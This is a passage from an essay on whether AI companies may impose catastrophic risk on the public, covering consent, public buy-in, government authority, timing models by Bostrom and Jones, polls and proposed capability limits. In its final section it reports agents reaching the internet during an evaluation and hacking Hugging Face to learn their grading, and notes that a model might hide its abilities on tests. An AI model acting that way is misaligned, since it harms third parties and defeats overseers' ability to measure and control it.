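Requiring everyone's consent also faces Hansson's objection that giving everyone a veto would forbid driving and coal fires. Russell can answer that drivers put one another at risk, while a few thousand people at AI companies put everyone else at risk and receive an unusually large share of the profits. Hansson's own rule permits imposing a risk only if it is part of a fair system that benefits each exposed person. No existing arrangement guarantees a farmer in Malawi any share in the benefits of superintelligence, so there is still an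 objection to imposing the risk on her, even if she has no veto.

One person has set a risk limit for the whole world before. During the Second World War, some American physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, told the novelist Pearl Buck years later that he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Given the world's population then, that limit meant about 7,000 expected deaths. The 1 in 1,000 risk in the example is more than 300 times as large. Compton's colleagues could also calculate why the atmosphere would not burn, while AI developers have no comparable theory.

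### Public support before development

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Russell signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI.

Requiring buy-in is more workable than requiring unanimous consent, and it puts the burden on those who want to go ahead. But the statement doesn't specify whose support counts. Approval by 70% of Americans could hardly count as approval by people in India, and if 70% of the world approved, more than two billion people would still face a risk they had rejected. Buy-in would make a decision more legitimate, but it would not mean that everyone affected had consented. It also can't include people not yet born,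 who would never exist if humanity died out.

Enforcement is also difficult. If only the countries whose citizens objected stopped development, everyone would still face whatever risk the others chose to run. Supporters therefore need an international agreement, which is hard to reach but would at least limit the risk for people outside the countries that build AI.

### Governments deciding for citizens

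Legislatures already accept risks on behalf of people who disagree, including the risks of roads, vaccines and nuclear power. A decision about superintelligence would have more authority if Congress approved it than if a chief executive did, because voters can remove their representatives and courts can enforce limits.

So far, the US government has mostly left the decision to the companies. In September 2026, six of them signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework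 binding. Even a binding audit requirement would not settle how much risk is acceptable.

Even an act of Congress would represent only about 4% of humanity. If China's government agreed too, almost four-fifths of the people exposed would still have no part in the decision. Draft articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001 address a smaller version of this problem, covering activities with a low probability of disastrous harm across borders. They would require a state to authorise such activities beforehand, notify countries that might suffer, and consult them about prevention. The articles never became a treaty and wouldn't let those countries veto an activity, but they would give the farmer's government a reason to demand the evidence.

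### The cost of waiting

Delaying superintelligence may also kill people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that developing it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will eventually die and superintelligence might cure ageing.

In his simplest calculation, people have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence, but about 1,400 if it removed ageing and left them with a healthy young adult's risk of death. If p is the chance that it kills everyone, going ahead lengthens the average life when

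(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, so p < 97%.

Bostrom doesn't conclude that anyone should accept a 97% risk. He then considers how fast safety research lowers the danger and whether people value distant years less than near ones. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach powerful AI fairly quickly and then pause before fully deploying it, because safety researchers could learn most from studying the finished system.

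A similar calculation gives the reduction in risk needed to justify a delay. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of those alive. If superintelligence would have saved them all, a year's delay helps the average person only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9% would justify the delay, but cutting it from 0.1% to zero would not. The case for delay therefore depends heavily on what safety researchers would achieve in that year, which is as hard to estimate as the risk itself.

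The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A surgical patient has agreed to the operation, but an 80-year-old who wants superintelligence soon and a 20-year-old who would rather wait must live with the same decision about when to build it. The comparison may also overlook a safer option, since narrower AI tools could help cure diseases without anyone building superintelligence.

Bostrom's calculation counts only people who already exist. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he had argued that if future lives count equally, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who never exists has lost anything. But the case for haste depends on leaving future people out, and nobody alive clearly has the authority to make that decision for them.

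The economist Charles Jones weighed the risk of extinction against income growth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and society chooses when to stop using it. Continuing is worthwhile while a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's income, because ten is the ratio of growth to risk. Jones starts the value of a year of life at six times a year's income, and it rises as people get richer because they have more to lose and need extra money less.

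In Jones's model, how long society should use AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, society should use AI for 40 years, which would raise incomes 55-fold and carry a 33% chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value somewhat faster, society should stop after about four and a half years, when incomes are 57% higher and the accumulated risk of extinction is about 4%. Jones also found that people would accept much more risk if AI lengthened their lives as well as raising their incomes.

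The same model can therefore justify a one-in-three chance of extinction or one in twenty-three, depending on preferences that vary from person to person. It also treats humanity as a single consumer. The Malawian farmer has the most to gain from a higher income, but the extra income might go to shareholders in California while she bears the same risk. These arguments may show that some risk would be worth taking if the benefits were shared fairly, but they don't show that anyone has agreed to it.

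### What polls and experts can add

Americans do not appear eager to accept these risks. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of US adults held that view and 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, cited by Our World in Data, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

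These results are good evidence against the claim that the public has tacitly accepted the risk. They can't show how much risk people would accept, because someone can worry about extinction and still think a 1 in 100,000 chance of it is worth taking for a cure for cancer. A survey that measured this would have to describe the risk and the benefit, and experts disagree about both.

Even a perfect survey with a favourable result would not be consent. Respondents give an opinion on the company's decision but don't authorise it. They usually haven't seen the evidence, and the company can go ahead whatever they answer. A thousand respondents also can't give permission for the millions who weren't surveyed. People who use chatbots haven't consented either, since they agreed only to use today's product and not to bear the risks of its successors.

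The 272 experts who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continue. For dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5%, falling to 12% if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. These figures need careful interpretation because "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, and a single bad hurricane can cause a loss that large. According to the study, forecasting tournaments that used a far stricter definition produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% over the same period.

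Its findings about responsibility are more useful here. Participants considered the affected public one of the most vulnerable groups, but gave it at most moderate responsibility for dealing with the risks. They assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The researchers describe a moral hazard: a developer that slows down puts itself at a disadvantage, while the benefit goes mostly to other people. A company with that incentive is badly placed to decide how much risk the public should accept.

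### Limits on capability

Accidents at AI companies have made some of the companies more willing to consider limits. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that in the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet during an evaluation and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. Amodei then called on the industry to "pace the frontier". Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

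On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The proposed measure is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. For example, a model that gives each word that actually comes next a 1 in 10 chance has a perplexity of 10.

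Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company could keep a model's perplexity above the limit and still train the model to be much better at hacking.

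People can agree to a limit on capability without knowing how likely a failure is, just as they can with the £500 cap on an agent's spending. But a perplexity limit would protect them only if perplexity reliably tracked how much harm a model can do, and Kaplan's objections give reasons to doubt that. Tests of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into secure networks or designing pathogens, would measure the capacity for harm more directly, but a model that recognises a test might hide what it can do.

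Agreed limits would also help when five companies each cite the other four as a reason not to wait, since none would lose its place by waiting. But if the companies set the limits and judge one another's safeguards, they will have accepted a common risk on everyone else's behalf, and a company close to a limit will have a strong interest in finding the safeguards adequate.
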